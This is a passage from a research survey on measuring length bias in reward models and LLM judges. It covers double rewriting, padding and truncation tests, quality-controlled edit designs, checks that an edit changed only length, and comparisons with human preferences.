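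The vowel test demonstrates the correction most clearly, but it is an easy case. GPT-4o corrects a typo whether it is adding or removing an initial vowel, so it is plausible to assume that the two edits have equal side effects. That assumption is less obviously true of lengthening and shortening an answer.

### What RATE found about length

Reber and colleagues then measured the effect of length on open reward models, including FsfairX, ArmoRM and a model from the company NCSOFT. They used IMDB film reviews and answers from ELI5, a collection of questions from people who want simple explanations. Double rewriting produced the much smaller length effects mentioned earlier.

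NCSOFT designed its model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length bias. Double rewriting suggests that the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the new model may penalize complex answers as a side effect. A developer who relies on the naive estimate could try to correct a bias that was mostly a correlation and create another fault.

Eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, printed with their ArmoRM scores, show the correction at work on real data. Four were originally short and four originally long. Most of the scores lie between 0.08 and 0.17, and averaging the differences gives:

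| Original answers | Effect using the original | Effect using two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Four short | +0.0291 | +0.0041 |
| Four long | +0.0085 | 0.0000 |
| All eight | +0.0188 | +0.0020 |

ArmoRM scores the longer text higher in all eight comparisons that include the original answer, but in only five of the eight where both texts are rewrites. This difference shows how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting, though eight answers are too few to establish the size of ArmoRM's length bias.

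Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact. This applies to studies that compare existing long and short answers, but it does not account for the results of experiments that lengthen a fixed answer, such as the padding test by Li and colleagues.

The naive estimate may also be larger partly because it compares texts that differ more in length. GPT-4o had no target length, only an instruction to make an answer "longer" or "shorter". In one example printed in full, a 71-word answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching grew to 117 words and then shrank to 56. Long and short answers in a dataset can easily differ by more than that. Reporting the effect per added word, or per doubling of length, would make the two methods easier to compare.

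### When lengthening and shortening leave different marks

The two comparisons can also give differences of opposite sign, as they do for the limb-shaking answer. The original scored 0.113, the long rewrite 0.127 and the final short version 0.138. The long text scored 0.013 higher than the original but 0.011 lower than the final version. ArmoRM may penalize the extra words, but the second rewrite may also have improved the prose further, since the final version clarifies a clause about opposing muscles that was garbled in the original.

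Suppose that the side effects of lengthening are worth λ points on average and those of shortening are worth s. In a double rewrite, the long text always comes from an instruction to lengthen and the short text always comes from an instruction to shorten. This holds whatever the original length was, so the estimate for both groups becomes

τ + λ − s.

The correction works only if λ equals s, and there are reasons to expect them to differ. A model lengthening an answer may add examples, qualifications and formal phrases, while one shortening an answer may drop links and caveats. If the judge rewards the added examples or penalizes the missing caveats, the error recurs in every pair, so rewriting back and forth will not remove it.

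The estimates are also biased if a second pass polishes the text more than the first, by some extra gain p. The estimate falls by p for originally short answers, because the short text has had two passes, and rises by p for originally long answers, because the long text has. A gap between ATU and ATT can therefore be a sign of this error, although the true effects in the two groups may also differ.

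Shortening is also harder to undo. In the experiment on helpfulness, one original answer listed five hit songs of the 2000s with their chart positions. Rewriting it to be less helpful reduced it to a single sentence with no songs. When GPT-4o was asked to make that sentence more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but still included no songs. Without the list, this second rewrite scored only 0.009 higher than the unhelpful version, whereas the original scored 0.043 higher.

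A long answer could also lose content if a model shortens it too aggressively. If the second rewrite then adds only filler, the short and long versions have the same content, which helps isolate length, but they no longer represent the original answer. If it invents facts to fill the space, the versions differ in content again. The eight ELI5 answers give a slight hint of such losses. All four short answers scored higher after being lengthened and shortened again, by 0.025 on average. The four long answers scored 0.009 lower on average after being shortened and lengthened again, though two of them rose slightly.

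Even when both versions have the same style, the assumption that style and length contribute separately to the score can fail. Suppose GPT-4o puts headings in both versions, and a judge gives a long answer a higher score for having them but a short answer a lower one. The resulting difference in scores would appear as an effect of length.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on the direction of edits. They train a model to explain reward models' preferences, and test each explanation by adding the supposedly rewarded behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Adding succeeded more often than removing in 21 of the 24 combinations of reward model and explanation method they report. For example, with GPT-4o's explanations of one Skywork reward model,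 adding succeeded 49.8% of the time and removing 44.3%.

If rewriting an answer generally raised its score, that would produce this pattern, because the gain would add to the effect of the additions and counteract the effect of the removals. But the lower-scoring answers also had more room to improve, and most of the behaviors weren't directly related to length. He and colleagues also object that predefined attributes may be too coarse to capture what a reward model responds to. This applies to length because GPT-4o can lengthen an answer with examples, qualifications or repetition, and a judge may react differently to each.

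### Applying the method to LLM judges

RATE's own results are all for reward models. Its formulas also apply to pointwise LLM judges if R stands for the judge's score, but a coarse scale can break the assumption that scores are additive. If the first rewrite already earns 10 out of 10, the judge cannot score any other version higher.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees the two rewritten texts together and chooses one instead of scoring each. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method with three LLM judges and added human labels for comparison. Without scores, side effects no longer cancel by simple subtraction. If the leftover differences favor the long text as often as the short one, they will usually pull the result towards an even split, so the experiment would understate a length bias without reversing it.

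Other studies of LLM judges use only one round of rewriting, though some apply it to both texts. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) illustrates its method with an answer to a commonsense question, which a language model rewrites in a verbose and a concise form. The verbose version concludes that (B) would be "the most appropriate answer in this case", while the concise one ends with "Answer: (B)." Comparing these two versions would be simpler than using RATE. Each has been rewritten exactly once, so b cancels if it is the same in both directions, and p does not arise, but the difference between λ and s would remain.

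*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also rewrites both texts once, but starts from two different answers. A model weakens a superficial feature in the better answer and adds it to the worse one. If the feature were length, a judge that switched to the worse answer would have let length outweigh a real difference in quality. As in CALM, the test could miss a moderate bias when the quality gap is large.

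## Trimming answers and crossing length with quality

Padding and paraphrasing are meant to change an answer's length without changing its quality. Even when they do, the verdicts have more than one possible explanation. A judge may choose the padded answer because it favors length or because it mistakes repetition for substance. It may choose the original because it penalizes length or because it penalizes filler, as a careful reader would. To separate these explanations, an experimenter also has to vary quality in a known direction and check whether the verdicts follow length or quality.

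### Longer or shorter, better or worse

The full design has four kinds of edit. Applied to the bread answer, they might look like this:

| | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Add "Freeze any part you will not eat within three days" | Recommend the fridge and add a sentence defending that advice |
| Shorter | Start from the fridge version, correct the advice and delete its defense | Delete the third item |

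In pairwise judging, these four edits produce only two kinds of pair. Adding the freezer advice and deleting the third item both create a pair in which the longer answer is better. Adding the fridge advice and removing it both create a pair in which the longer answer is worse. An experimenter needs both kinds of pair, because a judge can get either one right without reading the answers:

| How the judge chooses | Accuracy when the longer answer is better | Accuracy when the longer answer is worse | Difference |
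|---|---|---|---|
| By quality | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always the longer | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Always the shorter | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias by the difference in the last column. That difference has to be read alongside the accuracies, since it is zero for both a perfect judge and a random one.

That study sorts existing pairs into the two groups without editing any answers, so the groups may differ in difficulty. If the pairs with a shorter correct answer contain more convincing mistakes, even a judge that ignores length will do worse on them and appear to favor long answers. Building both kinds of pair from the same questions avoids this.

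Existing data may also contain almost no pairs in which the better output is the shorter one. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of human judges, always choosing the longer output would have found the better one 99.3% of the time. The judges found it 66.9% of the time. In a follow-up, a model wrote new outputs to reverse which one was longer, and returning judges compared the pairs again. But a model that has to write more words may use them for useful analysis, so the output that was supposed to be worse may have improved. *JudgmentBench* therefore does not claim to have separated length bias from quality.

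### Removing redundancy and cutting content

Trimming an answer can remove redundancy or content. If it removes only words that repeat what the answer already says, a fair judge should like the result at least as much as the original. If it removes facts, steps or caveats, a fair judge should usually like the result less. When a study reports only that an answer lost half its words, readers can't tell which verdict the judge should have given.

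Deleting the two padding sentences from the 71-word bread answer restores the 40-word original. The judge would then compare the same two texts as in the padding test, so trimming that only undoes padding adds no evidence. Trimming is more informative when the original author wrote the repetition, because the answers judges evaluate in practice contain that kind of wordiness. But then someone has to decide what is redundant. For example, the sentence about starch is unnecessary unless the reader wants to know why bread goes stale as well as how to keep it fresh.

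Cutting content is easier, because a program can cut the text off partway through. If it kept about the first 40% of the bread answer, the text would end at "Three habits slow this down:" and omit all three habits.

### Five judges on expanded and truncated answers

*Judging the Judges*, by Sadman Kabir Soumik, both lengthens answers without adding content and shortens them by cutting content. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. It then expanded each answer with elaboration but no new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178, about 2.8 times as long.

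Sixteen of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the original answers. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which text was actually longer. So in about a third of the pairs, choosing the longer text means choosing the original answer, which isn't a preference for filler.

For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut comprehensive answers at a sentence boundary, from an average of 485 words to an average of 182, or about 40% of their length. The complete answer is the right choice in these pairs.

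Five judges compared the pairs between April and June 2025 and could declare a tie. With the basic prompt, they had to give a verdict with reasons. With a second prompt, they had to write a step-by-step analysis first. A combined strategy added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, showed the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

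The table gives the signed bias score for the expansion pairs and the number of truncation pairs, out of 25, in which the judge chose the complete answer. Each cell lists the results in the order basic, step-by-step, combined.

| Judge | Signed score on 50 expansion pairs | Complete answer chosen, out of 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44, +0.46, +0.56 | 22, 25, 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40, +0.40, +0.32 | 25, 25, 22 |
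| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24, +0.32, +0.36 | 25, 24, 24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04, +0.26, +0.28 | 24, 23, 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12, +0.06, +0.14 | 25, 24, 25 |

These figures correct an earlier analysis that confused the answers' positions with their lengths. One passage of the paper still wrongly gives all five judges a negative score.

With the basic prompt, Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, a small margin out of 50. Claude's preference also depended on the prompt, since its score turned positive when it had to reason step by step. GPT-4o's score changed more, from −0.04 to +0.26.

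Criteria such as completeness and depth could encourage a judge to reward length, but the step-by-step prompt alone produced much of the change. The combined strategy counts disagreements between the two orders as ties, which by itself should pull scores towards zero, but four of the five judges scored higher with it than with the basic prompt.

### What the truncation test rules out

Soumik argues that the two tests together separate length from quality. A judge that responds only to length should score above zero on the expansion pairs, and one that responds only to quality should score zero or below, because the extra text is filler. Both should be nearly perfect on the truncation pairs, so those pairs do not distinguish the two judges.

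The paper's abstract nonetheless concludes from the truncation results that the preferences on the expansion pairs "cannot be reduced to length-only effects". This conclusion does not follow for Llama or the two Gemini models.

No judge came close to +1.00 on the expansion pairs, the score for always choosing the longer answer. This is a better argument for the same conclusion, but a judge could still respond to length alone and score lower, for example by declaring a tie when the difference is small and becoming more likely to pick the longer answer as the gap grows. The average gap was 114 words in the expansion pairs and 303 in the truncation pairs, so such a judge could score moderately on the first set and reach near-perfect accuracy on the second, much as Llama and the Gemini models did.

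With the basic prompt, Claude leaned slightly towards shorter answers on the expansion pairs but chose the complete answer in all 25 truncation pairs, so it cannot simply have been avoiding long answers. Soumik's interpretation, that Claude marks down filler but still rewards completeness, fits both results.

The complete answer always came first, so a judge that favored the first position would also have passed. Position bias probably had little effect on the results, though, because every judge still chose the complete answer in at least 22 of the 25 pairs with the combined strategy, which shows the answers in both orders.

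### When the longer answer is worse

A test can show whether a judge follows length or quality only if the longer answer is the worse one. CALM's padding test meets this condition, and Lukassen and colleagues ran it on seven LLM judges. Li and colleagues also made the longer answer worse, by planting a mistake in one answer and then doubling its length.

Four of Soumik's judges also appear in Li and colleagues' experiment:

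| Judge | Signed score on expansion pairs, basic prompt | Verdicts changed by padding the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 33.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers when quality was meant to be equal, but padding a flawed answer seldom changed its verdict. GPT-4o showed almost no length preference on the expansion pairs, yet padding changed a third of its verdicts when one answer contained a mistake. A judge's length preference between equally good answers may therefore be a poor predictor of whether length can make it miss an error. One possible reason for the difference is that Gemini 2.5 Pro detects mistakes more reliably, so length affects its verdicts less.

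The two studies used different questions and prompts. Li and colleagues asked, among other things, which answer was more complete, and GPT-4o's score in Soumik's experiment rose considerably when the prompt changed. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, but it does show that the expansion test can't replace the harder one.

For reward models, the school mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* nearly provides this kind of pair. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words.

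The experiment compares both correct versions with the same wrong solution, which is nearly the same length as the concise version and less than half as long as the verbose one. There is no verbose wrong solution, so the experiment covers the case in which the longer answer is better.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Verbose, after the correction described below |
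|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa probably reached 83.7% accuracy by choosing the longer solution, since it did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long. Comparing correct solutions with verbose wrong ones would have tested this directly. On those pairs, DeBERTa's accuracy should fall far below 50% if it rewards length, and the AllenAI model's should rise above 81.2% if it penalizes length.

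Fein and colleagues have evidence that the rewriting didn't simply make the correct solutions wrong. They measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activations between verbose and concise correct solutions, then removed that difference before the model computed its score. The AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on the verbose solutions and changed little on the concise ones. Accuracy should not have recovered so much if the longer solutions had become incorrect. The correction may also remove other traces of the rewriting, so it does not prove that length alone was responsible.

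Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) paired concise correct answers with longer wrong ones in *RM-BENCH*, which tests reward models. For chat questions, they had GPT-4o answer correctly and then inserted factual errors into a copy. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Each answer has three forms: detailed with Markdown formatting, detailed in plain text, and a concise summary. Comparing every correct form with every wrong form gives nine combinations, which also include detailed correct answers paired with concise wrong ones.

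In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". When the wrong sentence also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose by 0.19 to 4.66.

Their best-known result is that even the leading reward models of the time had a "hard accuracy" of only 46.6%, below chance. This average covers three comparisons:

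- concise correct against detailed wrong
- concise correct against detailed and formatted wrong
- detailed correct against detailed and formatted wrong

The answers in the first comparison differ in length and use no Markdown, those in the second differ in both length and Markdown, and those in the third differ mainly in formatting. The 46.6% therefore does not measure the effect of length alone. These reward models also date from 2024 or earlier.

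The length gap also varies widely between subjects. In chat, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), while the concise correct ones averaged 40. In code, the averages were 623 and 503. A summary a tenth as long as the detailed answer leaves out content as well as redundancy. A reward model that chooses the detailed wrong answer gives the error too little weight, but it may be responding to the information in the answer rather than its length.

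*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) goes further with a benchmark for judges that also receive images. It pairs correct long reasoning with incorrect short reasoning, and the reverse. For its hardest problems, the correct answer states only the result, and the incorrect answer is a long chain of reasoning. A judge that puts correctness first should still prefer the correct result. But only the long answer offers an explanation, so a wrong verdict again has two possible causes, the answer's length and its explanation.

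### When a longer answer carries more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the effect of information from the effect of length. They assume that the quality a judge e sees in an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

Q_e(z | x) ∝ D_e(z | x) + H_e(z | x).

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and they define it as independent of length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy. Conditional entropy is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the instruction, so H increases when an answer adds a new fact but not when it repeats itself exactly. An answer's win rate is then the share of comparisons in which the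 judge considers its quality higher than its opponent's.

They tested desirability and information mass separately, using a late-2023 preview of GPT-4 as the judge and to write the baseline answers. First, they varied desirability and kept information mass roughly constant. Prompts for biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers all produced win rates well below 50%, as did a prompt for lengthy answers full of unrelated detail. A prompt for sound reasoning raised the win rate above 50%. Pasting the same answer three times in a row, which triples its length but adds no information, also lowered its win rate to below 50%.

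They then asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for a change in desirability. The detailed answers had the highest information mass and win rate, and the concise ones had the lowest. A third prompt, "Quality Enhancement", asked for detail, relevance and logic.

Human judges compared the same answers. The table also gives win rates adjusted with the AlpacaEval length correction of Dubois and colleagues, and win rates from a second benchmark, AdapAlpaca. In AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a GPT-4 answer from the same 200-word band, so they compare a 450-word answer with one that has between 400 and 600 words.

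| Prompt | GPT-4 judge | Humans | GPT-4 judge, length-corrected | GPT-4 judge, same band | Humans, same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Moving from the concise to the detailed prompt raised the win rate by 50 percentage points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 51 points with humans, so GPT-4 did not favor detail more than people did on these answers. The length correction reduced the difference between the prompts to 19 points and put the Quality Enhancement answers 17 points below the human figure. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. If the extra words carried useful information, the correction wrongly lowered the win rate of the detailed answers.

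They also conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through information mass. The experiments support this less firmly. The concise and detailed prompts produced new answers, as in the AlpacaEval experiment, and in those answers information mass rose with word count. Pasting an answer three times does separate the two, but it has the same weakness as BabelJudge's copied sentences. Both parts of the formula also depend on the judge's own evaluation, so the formula can describe what a judge rewards but can't show whether the judge is right to reward it.

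Whether a preference for longer answers counts as a bias depends on which other features the researcher measures and holds fixed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if an answer's true quality does not depend on it once the question and the answer's other features are known. If those other features include information, length may well be spurious, and a judge that prefers detailed answers for their information has no length bias. If they don't include information, length is a proxy for it and counts as relevant.

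Hu and colleagues gave the concise, original and detailed answers to ten reward models, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They describe this as length bias, but they also say the detailed answers contained more information, which could equally explain the scores.

More information does not always make an answer better, either. In one of their examples, where the question was whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred a very long discussion of context and tone, while people preferred a shorter answer. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question did not require it. Rewarding unneeded information is a fault in a judge, and padding tests can miss it because good padding adds no information.

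Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a narrower standard, which requires only that verbosity alone never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. The model may still respond to length in other cases. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.40 on the expansion pairs is not in itself a failure, and GPT-4o's near-zero score does not show that it passes. The standard is easiest to apply where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics. For open-ended questions, somebody still has to decide how much detail the reader needed.

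## Checking that the edit changed only length

A language model told to change only an answer's length may change other things too, so someone has to check the result.

### What to check, and who can check it

An edit meant to change only length should meet five requirements:

| Requirement | Who or what can check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts | A second language model, or a person who compares the two texts | Either can overlook a missing caveat |
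| No new claims | A person, helped by a program that searches for risky phrases | Phrases that look like filler can assert something |
| Same correctness | An answer key or automatic tests for mathematics and code, an expert elsewhere | The final result can match the key while an added step is wrong |
| Similar fluency and formatting | A person for fluency, a program for headings and lists | Padding can be grammatical and still tedious |
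| Length in the intended range | A program that counts words | A correct count does not show what the extra words contribute |

Counting words is the easiest of these checks, and it would have caught the 16 "expansions" in *Judging the Judges* that came out shorter than the originals. Li and colleagues used a length check to find padded answers that missed their target range, then regenerated them.

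Other properties need human readers. For *Inside the Unfair Judge*, six graduate students compared 250 verbosity edits with the original answers. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence and completeness, among other things, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent. An average below 3 can show a general decline in quality, but an average of 3 can hide edits that damaged some answers if others improved enough to offset them. The share of edits rated exactly 3 is therefore worth reporting too. The completeness rating covers only whether the edit keeps the original's points, so it doesn't show whether the edit added new ones.

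### A false effect from a shared token limit

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes what can happen when nobody reads the texts. The experiment tested judgments of faithfulness rather than length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated two answers about each extract from a set of Turkish encyclopedia articles, one faithful to the extract and one contradicting it. Three LLM judges then had to pick the faithful answer. One of them, GLM-5.2, scored about 0.64 on 500 Turkish pairs and 0.96 on English pairs from a public benchmark, an apparent drop in accuracy of 32 percentage points.

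The result passed the usual tests. It first appeared in a sample of 50 pairs, with an accuracy of 0.54, and the larger sample narrowed the 95% interval to 0.60–0.68. The other two judges did better, in an order that matched their competence in Turkish. GLM's training data, as described in technical reports, was a plausible explanation. When Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00, which seemed to show, under controlled conditions, that the effect depended on the writer.

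Ballı then read the answers and found that none of DeepSeek's contradictory answers was well formed. Of these, 81.0% were the cut-off beginning of a pleasantry such as "Of course", and another 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word. The program had limited both judging and writing to five tokens, which is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but cut DeepSeek's answers to about two words. Gemini's answers went through separate code without that limit. After Ballı raised the writing limit to 300 tokens, 98.8% of DeepSeek's answers were valid and GLM's accuracy on them was 1.00.

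A larger sample reduces random error, but here it only added more broken texts. Ballı had noticed that the two writers' answers differed in length before finding the fault, and had explained the difference as a reason why a weaker judge might struggle. The same fault could be even harder to recognize in a padding experiment, because a judge that rejected a padded answer for stopping mid-sentence would appear to dislike long answers.

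The fault also distorted a real effect. Ballı measured how often each judge preferred an answer with a Markdown bullet in front of it to the same answer without one. DeepSeek's preference reversed between answers of a few words and longer ones. The short and long answers came from different sources, so length may not be the only cause, but the result suggests that holding formatting constant may not be enough, because the same formatting can affect a judge differently in short and long answers.

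Ballı argues that edits made by a fixed rule, unlike text that a model writes freely, come with an automatic check, because a program can compare the text before and after. Software engineers call such a check a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. To demonstrate this, Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 sentences and made it silently skip 20. Comparing the output with the originals identified every skipped sentence and every real change.

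That test was easy because it only had to detect whether the text had changed. The same idea works for BabelJudge's copied sentences, because a program can confirm that the padded answer is the original plus a repeated sentence. When a model writes the padding, a program can confirm that the original sentences are still there, but a person has to read what the model added.

How many texts to read depends on how common the fault is. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number needed for a probability C of seeing at least one faulty text is

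n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty text, a reader must check 7 texts if half are faulty, 13 if 30% are, and 44 if 10% are. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 texts for every combination of writing model, language and prompt, and reporting their average length and the share that are malformed. This is enough to find a fault that ruins most of the texts. If a padding model adds a new fact to one answer in twenty, the reader would need to check 90 texts for the same chance of seeing a case, and would also have to recognize the new fact.

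### Padding that changed the claim

Well-formed padding can still fail the check for new claims. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits overstated the claim, for example by deleting "may", and should have changed the verdict. The control edits, which should not have changed it, altered the formatting, formality or order of clauses, or made the sentence longer.

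Two kinds of control edit added length. Verbosity padding allowed only syntactic expansion, such as spelling out an abbreviation or unpacking a compound noun. Elaboration added a clause that renamed something already in the sentence.

One family of models made the edits, a second verified them and a third judged them. The verifier had to confirm that both sentences stated the same facts, that a control edit left the scope of the claim unchanged, that neither sentence referred to its source, and that both were equally formal. These checks and a 10% limit on changes in length removed 24.2% of the edits, most of them for exceeding the limit.

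Three people then labelled all 478 remaining pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. They decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words responsible. Chen and colleagues had committed in advance to excluding any kind of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Both kinds that added length fell below that bar:

| Control edit | Agreement between annotators | Verdicts changed |
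|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 1.000 | 2.9% |
| Formality | 0.976 | 5.3% |
| Clause order | 0.971 | 8.4% |
| Verbosity padding | 0.689 | Excluded |
| Elaboration | 0.404 | Excluded |

The study therefore does not estimate how often syntactic padding changes a verdict. Chen and colleagues report that longer sentences received slightly better grades, with correlations between 0.025 and 0.114 for the seven judges. But these correlations are based on different sentences, so they cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

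The problem came partly from the model that wrote the padding, which added phrases such as "as is often observed" and "as is well known". These read like filler, but they add claims about how often something happens or how widely it is accepted. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 length edits, most annotators thought that one sentence claimed more than the other, although the verifier had let these edits through. Three revisions of the prompt did not solve the problem. A program that rejected edits containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the rate to 10.9% in a second batch of 46.

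However, agreement between the annotators did not improve. One annotator thought that a clause like the one in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" strengthens the claim, and marked 32 of the 46 edits as doing so, while the other two almost never did. The instructions did not specify which reading to use, and both are reasonable.

The two batches add up to the 92 length edits in the final figures, so the 0.689 for verbosity padding probably includes padding from before the filter. Purely syntactic padding might have passed on its own. Even then the result would have had limited use, because the 10% limit seems to have applied to padding too, so a 30-word sentence could have grown by only three words. Li and colleagues, by comparison, doubled the length of whole answers.

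A high robustness rate can mislead, because a judge that rarely changes its verdict after any edit will also look robust to padding. In the rest of the study, Llama 4 Scout kept 97.9% of its verdicts after the harmless edits, the joint highest of the seven judges, but changed only 9.3% of them when the edit made the sentence claim too much. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 91.7% and changed 56.1%.

### Whether marking down padding is a mistake

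A padded answer that passes every check contains the same information as the original, but people disagree about which verdict is right when a judge compares the two. Some think equal content deserves a tie, while others think the original should win because redundancy makes an answer worse.

| Verdict | If equal content deserves a tie | If redundancy makes an answer worse |
|---|---|---|
| Padded answer wins | Wrong | Wrong |
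| Tie | Right | Misses a small fault |
| Original wins | Bias against length | Right |

Researchers have built both views into their measures. KC counts the original as the correct choice. *Judging the Judges* describes Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o as "more quality-sensitive" than the other judges because they mark down filler and still reward completeness. By contrast, Lukassen and colleagues count it as bias when the better answer loses because it was padded, as it did with some judges in their 2026 study. The repetitive list test avoids this dispute because a judge fails only if it prefers the padded answer.

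A tie is easiest to justify when the prompt defines quality narrowly. A judge assessing accuracy has no reason to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, and a judge told to ignore length breaks its instructions if it marks an answer down for padding. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that whether an edit should change a verdict depends on the criterion. A change in formality should affect a judgment of tone but not a judgment of whether a claim fits its evidence.

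The case for penalizing repetition is stronger when the prompt asks which answer is more helpful, because repetition takes the reader's time and can bury the useful part. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) borrow their measure of bias from fairness research, but they note that verbosity, unlike gender or race, is something an evaluator should take into account. If they are right, padding changes an answer's quality as well as its length. A judge that prefers the original is then responding to a real fault in the padded answer, and the experiment has not shown a length bias.

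A judge can reasonably penalize padding, but only up to a point. Preferring the 40-word bread answer to its 71-word version is easy to defend, but choosing the answer that recommends the fridge because the correct one repeats itself would be much harder to defend. Pairs like CALM's fall between these cases, since both answers may be correct and one merely clearer. If padding makes the clearer answer lose, the judge may have penalized the padding too heavily, or the answer's advantage may have been so small that a reasonable penalty outweighed it.

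### What human readers prefer

Human choices can help set the size of the penalty. Saito and colleagues questioned the assumption that lengthening a text would not affect an ideal judge, and used human choices as their standard instead. They first had GPT-4 compare answers that Vicuna-7B had written to three creative writing prompts. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. They acknowledged that the longer answers may simply have been better.

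They then used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired conversations in which a person has chosen the more helpful assistant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually agreed with the person who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with one who had chosen the shorter. The measure of bias is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer).

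The length bias score was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. A positive score is supposed to mean that the judge favors length more than people do. Both judges are long outdated. Nobody had edited the conversations, so differences between the conversations other than length could also have influenced the verdicts.

Mistakes in the human choices can also produce a positive score. Suppose that the longer answer really is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and that people choose the worse answer 20% of the time regardless of length. They will choose the shorter answer in 38 pairs, 14 of them by mistake, and the longer answer in 62 pairs, 6 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would disagree with people on 37% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 10% of the pairs where they chose the longer one, so it would score +0.27 without any length bias. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per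 pair, and those choices tended to favor longer answers, so such mistakes may account for part of GPT-4's 0.328.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare edited answers. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o answer each one, and used double rewriting to make a longer and a shorter version of each answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Judges could declare a tie and had to justify their choice. They did the same for four other features, including jargon and vagueness, with 100 pairs each.

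They report a skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, here the longer one. They also report a miscalibration rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. Average miscalibration over all five features was 39.4%. For length alone, it must have been at least 26%, the difference between the human and reward model preference rates, and below about 44%, given the published figures for the other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested as LLM judges, also departed from human choices and often favored the exaggerated versions, but the 60.1% applies only to the reward models.

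The human skew rate of 33.7% probably means that people liked the longer versions less, not that they saw no difference. Without ties and three-way splits, 89 of the 100 pairs remained. The majority preferred the longer version in 30 of these and the shorter version in the other 59. The signed bias score is about −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the reward models.

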